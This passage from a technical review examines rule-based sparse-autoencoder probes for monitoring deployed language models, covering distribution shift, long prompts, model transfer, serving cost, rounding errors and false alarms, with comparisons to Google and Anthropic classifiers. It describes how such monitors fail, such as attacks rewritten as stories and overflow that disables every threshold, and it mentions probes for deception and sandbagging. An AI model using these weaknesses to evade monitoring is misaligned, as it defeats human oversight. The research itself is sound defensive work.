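*GateWatch* chooses features by their performance on familiar data, which may not reveal such differences. The printed spam rule uses mainly early and late layers, and the printed IT/HR rule uses layers 9 and 41. The results for dense probes are a reason to test both rules on new data, but they don't show that the rules would fail.

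### Longer contexts

In very long prompts, chance firings become a problem even for features that rarely produce them. A feature that fires by chance on one token in a million will do so at least once in about 59% of 900,000-token prompts, and at least twice, which is enough for COUNT2, in about 23%.

Prompts of this length occur. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained dense probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts padded with code. The harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

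| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 scores, each the largest at any token | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Largest attention-weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
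| Attention-weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

A 200-token attack makes up only 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average score. Taking the largest score avoids this problem, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-offs using short prompts, which have far fewer chances for false alarms.

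A rule with ANY features built from short texts runs the same risk. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens mostly solved the problem for dense probes. The closest equivalent for a rule would be a condition such as "fires at least three times within ten tokens", which *GateWatch* doesn't offer. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

### Changed base rates

When positives become rarer, a feature can keep firing on the same share of each class. But the best way to combine features may change. Suppose two features each fire on 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless messages, independently within each class:

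| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy on balanced data | Correct flags if one message in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either fires | 99% | 9.75% | 94.6% | 1.0% |
| Flag if both fire | 81% | 0.25% | 90.4% | 24.5% |

A builder who chooses between the rules by their accuracy on balanced data will pick the OR rule. In deployment, 99% of that rule's flags will be false alarms. The AND rule misses more attacks but raises far fewer false alarms.

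Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weight the errors when they choose a cut-off. False alarms on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A rule has no cut-off, but we could use the same weights to choose which rule to keep. With only the first two weights, OR scores 50 × 0.0975 + 5 × 0.01 = 4.93 and AND scores 50 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.19 = 1.08. A lower score is better, so we would keep AND.

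The *GateWatch* task on AI-generated text involves a shift of this kind, from balanced training data to a test set dominated by one class.

### A new or updated model

Changing the model can cause all three failures. SAE training fits each threshold feature to one model's activations. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so the same feature may fire more often, less often or on different texts. A replacement model's activations may have entirely different coordinates.

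Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred dense probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have equally wide residual streams and the same number of layers, but the transferred probes performed at chance. An encoder row uses the same coordinates as a dense probe, so it should fail in the same way.

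To solve this, they describe each input by its similarity to several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. They run the anchors through each model and measure the angle between the input's activations and those of every anchor. This gives one number per anchor for any model, so a probe can move from one model to another without new labels. Moved probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem had an average AUROC of 78.0%, compared with 81.8% for probes trained directly on the target model. They therefore kept 88% of the performance above the chance level of 50%. The average share kept was at least 85% in every group of tasks.

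The method can still fail. On GPT-OSS-20B, the moved maths probe scored 52.4%, although a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5%. Bakker and Louizos also found that anchored probes held up better than standard ones after fine-tuning and after weight compression.

A rule could set thresholds on the angles, and each anchor's text would show what the condition on that anchor refers to. But the main results come from weighted sums over hundreds of anchors, so they don't show whether four anchors would be enough.

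### Why sparsity might help, and why it might not

Researchers had hoped that sparse probes would cope better with data unlike their training data. In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the idea by separating three kinds of pattern in training data: noise, which doesn't recur even in new examples from the same source; spurious correlations, which recur in that source but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere.

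With enough data, most probes ignore noise, so their performance on data unlike the training data depends on whether they use the true signal or spurious correlations. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can use many weak correlations at once, while a probe with a few features can use fewer of them. If a few SAE features match the concept, the sparse probe should use only those.

The argument has two weak points. A spurious correlation can have a clear feature of its own, as with the formatting habit in the A/B example, and may predict the training labels better than the concept does. A small probe also has less redundancy. Suppose a probe takes a majority vote of five independent signals, each right 80% of the time. The probe is right 94.2% of the time, or 89.6% if a shift in the data makes one signal no better than a coin flip. With 25 such signals, accuracy starts at 99.96% and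 falls only to 99.6% if five of them become coin flips. Real signals overlap, so the benefit of having more would be smaller.

### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith and colleagues tested the argument on prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A probe had to classify prompts by whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model would refuse. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The shifted test set came instead from AdvBench, an internal chat dataset, and a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look toxic.

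The researchers made both sets harder. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some harmful requests. They also put some requests inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request, which made the whole prompt harmless.

| | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and one optimised string of text | Two different jailbreak prompts |
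| Harmless tasks | Count the words; ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

They trained the probes on layer 20. In most experiments, they took each feature's largest value across the prompt, though using its value at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. They chose features for the SAE probes by difference in means or with an L1 penalty, and the two methods gave similar results.

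The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes that used a single SAE feature were generally much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same sources, but they did worse than the dense probe on shifted data. The post describes their performance there as "distinctly worse" in one place and calls the gap small in another. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

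The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which draws on all its features. On familiar test data, their AUROC was about 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations. On shifted data, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the SAE further trained on chat. Part of the problem therefore comes from information the SAE loses, rather than from limiting the number of features.

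Smith and colleagues suggest four possible explanations, and think several of them apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- The SAE may represent the relevant concepts poorly.
- Some necessary directions may be missing from the SAE.
- The SAE may represent spurious correlations as clearly as the true signal.

The harmless tasks suggest how this could happen in a short rule. A weapons feature fires both on a request to build a bomb and on a request to count the words in that request. A rule could include the exception "unless the user asks for a word count", but that exception wouldn't help when the user asks for synonyms. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones here requires comparing parts of the text, as do the relational tasks on which *GateWatch* does badly. The researchers did not test whether such exceptions explain their results.

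The experiment is limited as evidence against sparse probes because the dense probe scored 0.999, so the results could show a disadvantage for sparse probes but hardly any advantage. The researchers had also used SAE features to clean the data before the comparison. A question-mark feature separated the classes well because only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, so they corrected this and other formatting differences. The dense probe's score therefore doesn't reflect the effect of shortcuts that SAE features had helped to find.

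### Marks's objection

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people can understand, he wrote, sparse probes on those concepts might not generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested the broader hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this could have been true, but that the arguments for it were fairly weak.

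One of the post's authors replied that this experiment was only one reason the team had become pessimistic about SAEs. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, and problems such as absorption and missing features had become clear. He also argued that the result counts against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about and a dense probe does it well. He said a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the right concepts.

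A rule-based probe with a short rule can fail on new data because the SAE lacks the right features, or because using few features doesn't protect against distribution shift even when the SAE has the right ones.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to approve some and exclude others. He cites his team's earlier work with biographies, in which gender was a known spurious correlation and the team could remove its influence without labelled data that isolated gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words worked well on the same task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubts that such methods would often be necessary, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

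A short rule makes it easy to exclude suspicious features, but doing so may not be enough. According to David and Fomin, Fomin's study found that shortcuts among SAE features did not account for the drop in performance on new datasets.

### From synthetic to real data

A probe trained on synthetic text may learn stylistic patterns of the model that generated the text. A feature for those patterns can stop firing on real text, while a feature for a topic may keep firing even when the topic no longer predicts the label. The best result for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), a vendor's own account of work for a customer. SAE probes handled the change from synthetic to real data better than other probes did in that work.

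Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train only on synthetic messages. It ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and trained an SAE with 32,768 features on a mix of English and Japanese text. It compared probes by recall, the share of personal details each one found. On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the probes on raw activations and several attention probes. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe's recall when the exact boundaries of each detail had to be found, and had higher recall when finding at least half of the detail was enough.

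The SAE probe was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, so a random forest resembles a rule-based probe more than logistic regression does, but it is far too large to read. Single-feature splits also suit SAE features better than raw coordinates. This may have contributed to the SAE probe's lead, although Goodfire tried several classifiers for each kind of input and used the best. The attention probes on raw activations could combine coordinates, and they came closer to the SAE probe's performance.

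Goodfire offers several reasons its result differs from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may be larger, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, and the probe labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 supports poorly. In a separate comparison on data like the training data, SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and mixed text but not in English alone. The probes also processed text in pieces of at most 128 tokens, which controlled input length.

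The result shows that SAE features can be useful when the test data differs from the training data, but it doesn't show that a rule with four of them would be. Finding a phone number in a short text also depends mainly on content, unlike judging whether a user means harm.

### Useful features that the training data don't reveal

The closest evidence on rule-based probes comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, in which Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on single SAE features to detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. With a fixed cut-off, such a probe is a rule with one threshold feature, although its threshold comes from labelled data instead of the SAE.

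They chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate at layer 31 of a chat version of Gemma 2, compared with about 90% for a dense linear probe. On other datasets, neither kind of probe was consistently better:

| Test data | Result for probes trained on SQuAD, layer 31 |
|---|---|
| IDK, similar questions about short passages | A few of the best SAE features matched the dense probe |
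| Equations, some with unknown variables | Several SAE features and the dense probe did well |
| Questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people | A few of the best SAE features did well; the dense probe did badly |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | The SAE features did badly |

Probes with more features were more accurate on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single feature. The researchers found that the SAE at layer 20 did contain features that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but training on SQuAD had not selected them. *GateWatch* has the same weakness, because it ranks features by how well they separate the training classes.

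Dense probes face a similar selection problem. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on examples of a model deceiving others in role-play, then tested the probes on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They searched the top 100 principal components, the directions in which the training activations varied most, for a smaller set that would work on the new data.

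| AUROC | Concealed insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Same training data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Same training data, components chosen using test-task labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the test task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe with weights from the role-play data nearly matched one trained on the test task when it used only 8 to 15 components, chosen with labelled examples from the test task. Because the choice relied on those labels, the result shows what was possible but isn't a fair estimate of performance on unknown data. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all of them, so the directions that helped most on the training data were not the ones that carried over to the test task.

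Yoo and Skapars gave the language model the training examples at either end of each component, but no data from the test tasks. They had it describe the contrast between the two ends and score how well that contrast would generalise, then kept the 19 components with the highest scores in both of two runs. For insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best choice of components, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. On a third test task, the ordinary probe already did well, leaving little room to improve. The study covers one model and one training dataset.

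These components are dense directions, but the method would be easy to try on SAE features, many of which already have descriptions. A language model or a person could use the descriptions to rate how likely each candidate feature is to work on new data before the search for a rule begins. This would favour "promotional offer" over "full stop at the end", for example, but would fail where the descriptions are wrong.

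### A test protocol

The first step is to hold out whole datasets, not just individual examples. With five sources of spam, the builder fits the rule on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each source has been the test set once. The builder has to redo the whole procedure each time, including the ranking of features, because using data from the test source to choose features makes the test too easy. Comparing the five rules also shows which features are selected repeatedly.

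The validation examples used to choose between rules should come from yet another source, because examples that resemble the fit data reward the same shortcuts. Kramár and colleagues validate and test on different distributions for a related reason, to avoid choosing cut-offs on the final test distribution. The validation score should also reflect how rare positives will be when the probe is in use.

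The tests should include both small and large shifts from the training data, since Stacey and colleagues found that 54% of the papers they surveyed tested only one type. They also recommend strong baselines. For a rule-based probe, the baselines should include a dense probe that reads the same layers and tokens and, where possible, a method that needs no training.

The builder can easily create some shifts by taking messages with known labels and adding a signature, removing the final full stop, changing the capitalisation or translating the text. To test length, they can put a short attack at the beginning, middle or end of a long harmless document. None of these changes should alter the label, so a changed decision points to a weakness in the rule. Smith and colleagues tested the opposite case by putting a harmful request inside a harmless task, which changes the label but keeps most of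 the words the same.

For each test set, the results should include how often each feature fires on positives and on negatives, as in the table of invented spam results. These two rates show which feature failed and how, which can't be determined from a low accuracy score alone.

Evaluations should report a probe's worst result beside its mean. Kramár and colleagues' ten-token probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, but it missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. In David and Fomin's experiments on Llama, an instruction to read the message carefully lowered AUROC by only 0.44 points on average, but on one dataset AUROC fell from 83 to 63. Gains on other datasets hid this drop in the average.

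The worst score also needs an error bar, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually an underestimate.

Once the rule is in use, its operators can compare each feature's firing rate with its rate on the test data. The rule already checks whether each feature fires, so counting the results adds little work. A sudden rise can indicate that a feature fires too often, and a fall can indicate that it has stopped firing on ordinary messages. But operators can't detect a broken link from the rate if the feature fires as often as before.

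A feature's overall firing rate is a poor guide to missed attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a feature fires on 90% of attacks and 5% of other messages. If it stops firing on attacks, its overall rate falls from 5.09% to 5.00%. With 100,000 messages a day, chance typically changes the daily rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so operators could not reliably detect the fall from one day's figures. To detect such failures, they need to run known attacks through the probe regularly, add newly discovered ones, and have people label a sample of ordinary traffic. They should repeat the full set of tests whenever the model changes.

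## Running many probes on a deployed model

A company that runs a language model may want to check every request for spam, leaked personal details, dangerous topics and dozens of other things. Each check needs its own probe, and the probes share a graphics processor (GPU) with the model. Spanioli and David built a serving system called GateWatchServe for this situation. Their tests of it are the main source of figures on the computational overhead of rule-based probes.

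### What a probe costs

A server groups many requests into a batch. It processes each prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. A probe adds to the server's load in several ways:

- Its weights take up GPU memory.
- It needs some arithmetic for every token it reads.
- If it reads more than one token, it has to store something for each request between tokens, such as whether a feature has fired so far. This is its state.
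- Its weights and state leave less memory for the key–value (KV) cache, which holds the attention layers' results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

With a smaller cache, the server can work on fewer or shorter requests at once. A probe can therefore slow the service down even when its own computation is fast.

The simplest way to let probes read every layer is to save the residual stream at each layer and run all the probes at the end. Spanioli and David's server handled up to 8,192 tokens in one step. Saving 3,584 two-byte numbers per token at each of 42 layers takes up to about 2.3 GiB per step. In their test, this buffering alone cut throughput (tokens generated per second) by 7.2% and cache capacity by 6.2%.

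### How GateWatchServe runs a rule

GateWatchServe avoids the buffer by reducing activations to bits as soon as a layer produces them. Before serving starts, it lists the distinct features that the probes use, so probes with the same feature share one encoder row. At each layer that a probe reads, it computes one bit per feature using only the encoder rows it needs, and it keeps no copy of the activations.

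The system then updates the token rules. A LAST feature takes the newest bit, an ANY feature switches to 1 the first time it fires and stays at 1, and a COUNT2 feature needs a two-bit counter. After the model's last layer, the system uses each probe's bits to look up its answer. Spanioli and David call this method layer streaming.

The answer can change as the text grows. The table follows the two-feature spam rule (an offer anywhere, and no name at the last token) through a message one token at a time:

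| Latest token | Offer fired so far | Name fired at this token | Decision if the text ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get | 0 | 0 | pass |
| your | 0 | 1 | pass |
| free | 1 | 0 | flag |
| prize | 1 | 0 | flag |
| John | 1 | 1 | pass |

For a finished prompt, the operator can use the probe's decision at the last token. If the probe monitors the answer while the model writes it, the operator has to decide when to act on a flag. Acting on the first flag would stop this text at "free", even though the rule doesn't flag the complete message.

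ANY and COUNT2 features also conflict with prefix caching, a common technique in which the server reuses cached results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The model doesn't recompute activations for the shared text, so the probe can't determine whether a feature fired there. Spanioli and David switched prefix caching off in their throughput test. To keep it on, an operator would have to save the token-rule bits along with the cache.

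### Looking up the answer in a table

A five-gate rule uses at most six features, so it has at most 64 possible inputs. GateWatchServe computes the answer for each input in advance and stores the answers as the bits of one 64-bit number.

Take the spam rule from the Compile example, (*b*₁ OR *b*₂) AND NOT *b*₃, where *b*₁ stands for an offer, *b*₂ for urgent wording and *b*₃ for a name at the end. The system converts the three bits to an index:

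*j* = *b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + 4*b*₃

If the answer at index *j* is 1, that row adds 2ʲ to the table value.

| *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ | Index *j* | Answer | Adds to the table value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

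The table value is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, or 1110 in binary. The system reads an answer by shifting this number right by the index *j* and keeping the last bit. A message with only an offer has the input 100 and the index 1. Shifting 1110 by one place gives 111, which ends in 1, so the probe flags the message. If the message also ends with a name, the input is 101 and the index is 1 + 4 = 5. Shifting by five places gives 0, so the probe does not flag it.

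The lookup takes the same time for every rule of up to six features, so a five-gate rule runs as fast as a one-gate rule. The gate budget therefore affects a rule's readability much more than its speed on the GPU. The budget also keeps the table small, since a ten-gate rule can use eleven features, which would require a table of 2,048 bits.

### Memory for one probe

Spanioli and David give the memory for a rule with *K* features and *G* gates, on a model whose residual stream is *d* numbers wide, as

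*K*(2*d* + 8) + 4*G* bytes

Each feature needs an encoder row of *d* two-byte weights, plus eight bytes for its bias and threshold. Each gate takes four bytes. For Gemma-2-9B, *d* is 3,584, so a feature takes 7,176 bytes. An average rule with 3.8 features and 3.5 gates needs 27,283 bytes, or about 26.6 KiB, nearly all of it for encoder rows. The reported average is 26.3 KiB, which is consistent with an average of 3.75 features before rounding.

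An SAE probe that stores the full encoder needs 115,261 KiB, about 4,380 times as much as a rule. The saving would usually be smaller, because an SAE probe can store only the encoder rows it uses. It uses 265 on average, which take about 1.8 MiB, or 71 times as much as a rule. SAE probes at the same layer can also share one encoder. In the serving test, 1,000 SAE probes at layer 20 needed 115 MiB in total, while 1,000 rules needed 26 MiB.

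Dense logistic probes at one layer are even smaller. Each needs one two-byte weight per coordinate, or about 7 KiB, and 1,000 of them took 6.8 MiB in the same test. Elsewhere in the paper, Spanioli and David give the size of a logistic probe as 112.6 KiB and conclude that it takes 4.3 times the memory of a rule. Based on the serving test's figures, however, a rule takes about four times the memory of a logistic probe.

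### The test with 1,000 probes

Spanioli and David ran Gemma-2-9B on one GPU with vLLM, a widely used serving program. They tested each kind of probe separately, with 1,000 probes at a time. The percentages in the table are relative to the same server without probes. Tail latency is the time per generated token that only the slowest 1% exceed, measured at eight requests per second.

| 1,000 probes of one kind | Weights | State per request | Cache capacity | Throughput | Rise in tail latency |
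|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 20, last token** | | | | | |
| Logistic, streamed | 6.8 MiB | none | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.6% |
| Rules | 26 MiB | none | 99.9% | 97.6% | 1.0% |
| **All layers and tokens** | | | | | |
| Logistic, buffered | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% | not run |
| Logistic, streamed | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% | 8.4% |
| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% | 23.7% |
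| SAE probes storing only their own rows | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% | 95.5% |
| Rules | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% | 5.5% |

With access to all layers and tokens, the rules slow the server least, but the two logistic rows show that most of this advantage comes from streaming, which also works for logistic probes. The buffered version averages every activation over the tokens before applying the weights, so it has to store 42 × 3,584 averages for each request. The streamed version applies the weights as it processes each token and keeps one running number per probe. This gives the same result because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Streaming the logistic probes raises throughput from 85.1% to 95.8%, and replacing them with rules adds only 1.3 points.

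Attention probes can also work from running totals. Their score is a fraction, and each new token adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator. Kramár and colleagues give an algorithm that uses little compute to update the score as each token arrives, instead of recomputing it from the start.

At layer 20, the logistic probes are slightly faster than the rules and use a quarter as much memory. Saving time and memory is therefore a reason to prefer rules only over probes that read many layers, and the accuracy of those probes on these tasks is unknown.

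The test measured overhead on one model, one type of GPU and one serving program. Only 48 of the rules were real, and the others were synthetic copies with the same gates, layers and token rules but randomly chosen features. This probably overstates the overhead, because real rules for related tasks would share more features. The dense and SAE probes outside layer 20 had random weights, which doesn't affect their speed. The requests in the latency test were short, with 512 prompt tokens and 128 generated ones.

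### When rounding changes a decision

GPUs round their results, and a tiny rounding difference can change a bit when a value is close to a threshold. Gemma-2-9B ran in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. If an encoder result is 2.504 on one run and 2.497 on the next, a feature with a threshold of 2.5 fires only the first time.

Such differences arise even on the same machine, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. If a chip rounded every intermediate sum to bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 would be 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) would be 258, because 257 doesn't exist in that format and rounds down to 256. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests are in the batch, so the same message can produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

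Spanioli and David compared 7,014 decisions made inside vLLM with those of a separate reference program, and 14 (0.20%) differed. They had already confirmed that the lookup tables give the right answers when the input bits are the same, so the input bits must have differed between the two programs. With only 14 mismatches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.3%.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) studied the problem in more detail, using logistic probes and small neural networks instead of rules. Khatri ran three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at three batch sizes and in three number formats, and measured how often the same probe gave a different decision on the same film review or text message.

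| Token the probe reads | Decisions that changed | If both runs generated the same tokens | If the tokens differed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

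Rounding almost never matters at the prompt, but during generation it sometimes changes which token the model picks, and from then on the probe reads a different text. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. By the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens for 25% of texts.

Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. At the 20th token, 6,671 decisions changed from negative to positive and 6,813 changed the other way. The probes' AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points, so they still ranked the texts almost identically.

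It is unclear how much of this carries over to rules. A rule has several thresholds that rounding can push an activation across, but a flipped bit changes the decision only if the other bits don't already determine it. In (*b*₁ OR *b*₂) AND NOT *b*₃, *b*₁ makes no difference when *b*₂ or *b*₃ is 1. If an ANY feature fires well above its threshold at one token, rounding at the other tokens can't change its bit. If it never fires clearly, each extra token is another chance for rounding to push it over the threshold.

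Rule-based and dense probes can both flip their decisions in close cases, but a dense probe's score shows that a case was close. A rule gives the same "yes" whether a feature passed its threshold easily or barely. An operator could record how far each feature was from its threshold and treat the closest cases as uncertain, but GateWatchServe stores only the pass/fail bits.

Numeric overflow could cause a more serious failure without raising an error. Numbers in the float16 format can't exceed 65,504, and one of the models, Gemma-3-4B, produces larger activations. Khatri found that in float16, every activation recorded from the middle layer onwards was NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an invalid result. Under standard computer arithmetic, NaN never counts as above a threshold, so every threshold feature at those layers would be 0 and the spam rule would pass every message. A server should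 check for NaN before it applies the thresholds.

For probes that read generated text, Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on batch size, running the finished text through the model again in a fixed way before probing it, or at least measuring how often decisions change. In float32, a more precise format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 decisions. These rates come from two easy tasks and batches of at most 16 requests. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to batch size because they work on harder data and at low false-alarm rates.

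### Too many false alarms and no cut-off to raise

If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a rule that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests raises 95 correct alerts and about 4,995 false ones. Checking them all at three minutes each would take about 250 hours. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

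A rule has no cut-off to raise, but the operator can give each row of its truth table a score, such as the share of past messages in that row that were spam. In the invented results for 400 messages used earlier to check the two-feature rule, this share is 89% for an offer without a name, 75% for an offer with a name, 18% for neither and 4% for a name alone. The operator can then choose how far down this list to flag:

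| Messages flagged | Spam caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Offer without a name | 76% | 9% |
| Any offer | 85% | 12% |
| Everything except a name without an offer | 99% | 77% |

This gives the operator some choice, but even the strictest setting has a false-alarm rate of 9%. A rule with six features allows finer steps because it has up to 64 rows. But most of Spanioli and David's tasks have 924 fit examples, or about 14 per row, which is too few to estimate most of the shares well.

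The builder can also prepare several rules, from lenient to strict, and let the operator switch between them. Each extra rule takes up only about 26 KiB, but it needs its own test. Zero false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples is only just enough to show that a rule's true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%.

Requiring several rules to agree helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because real rules for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. If three rules each catch 95% of attacks, wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests and make independent errors, all three will flag about 86 of every 100 attacks and only about 12 of every 100,000 harmless requests. In Spanioli and David's ten-task voting experiment, all three rules were wrong on 8.2% of examples, compared with about 2.4% if their errors had been independent.

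The remaining option is to send flagged requests to a slower and more accurate classifier instead of blocking them. In the example, that classifier would receive 5,090 requests, about 5% of the traffic. If it confirmed 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests it received, about 90 correct alerts and 50 false ones would remain. The harmless requests that the rule wrongly flags may also be harder than average for the second classifier, so the number of false alerts could be higher.

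### What Google and Anthropic use

Google and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes for live traffic. Their probes are dense, produce an adjustable score and pass some requests to a second classifier.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues tested a version of their probe with two cut-offs. It allows requests that score below the lower cut-off, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini on every request also had a lower error than Gemini. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

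In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe used in Anthropic's system for detecting assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations of every layer and produces a score at each token of the request and the answer. They estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

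The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and differ only later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token *t* by

*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(*z*ₛ/τ)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's smoothed score before conversion to a probability, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless beginning a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot.

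Training also averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. One token with a score of 8 among fifteen with −2 gives an average of about −1.4, so a single spike doesn't raise an alarm. In use, the system keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number per request. An ANY feature doesn't have this protection against a stray firing.

If the moving average passes a cut-off, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The final score combines both:

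*z* = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so the classifier's score could outweigh the probe's if the final cut-off were zero. On a set of collected attacks, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a month-long shadow deployment starting December 1, 2025. The system classified real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it escalates requests instead of refusing them. It reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared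 with 23.7% for the first version.

The probe contributed less to the low flag rate than the published comparison suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, to about 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues also report rates of 0.073% for their own implementation of the previous generation and 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe. The probe clearly reduced compute, to about an eighth of what that two-stage system used. The paper doesn't report what share of the flagged requests were really harmful.

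Probes that read every layer gave the best results in their tests, and probes that read fewer layers missed more attacks. This is another reason to suspect that the dense probes compared with Spanioli and David's rules would have done better if they had read other layers as well as layer 20.

A short rule could replace the dense probe as the first stage, but it would contribute less, because its output would be 1 for every escalated request and couldn't help the second stage tell them apart. The rule would also have to catch nearly every attack, because requests it doesn't escalate never reach the second classifier. The five-gate Search rules average about 80% accuracy, which on balanced data means their miss and false-alarm rates average about 20%. Some rules do much better, such as the spam rule at 96%, but nobody has published a test of a rule in this role.
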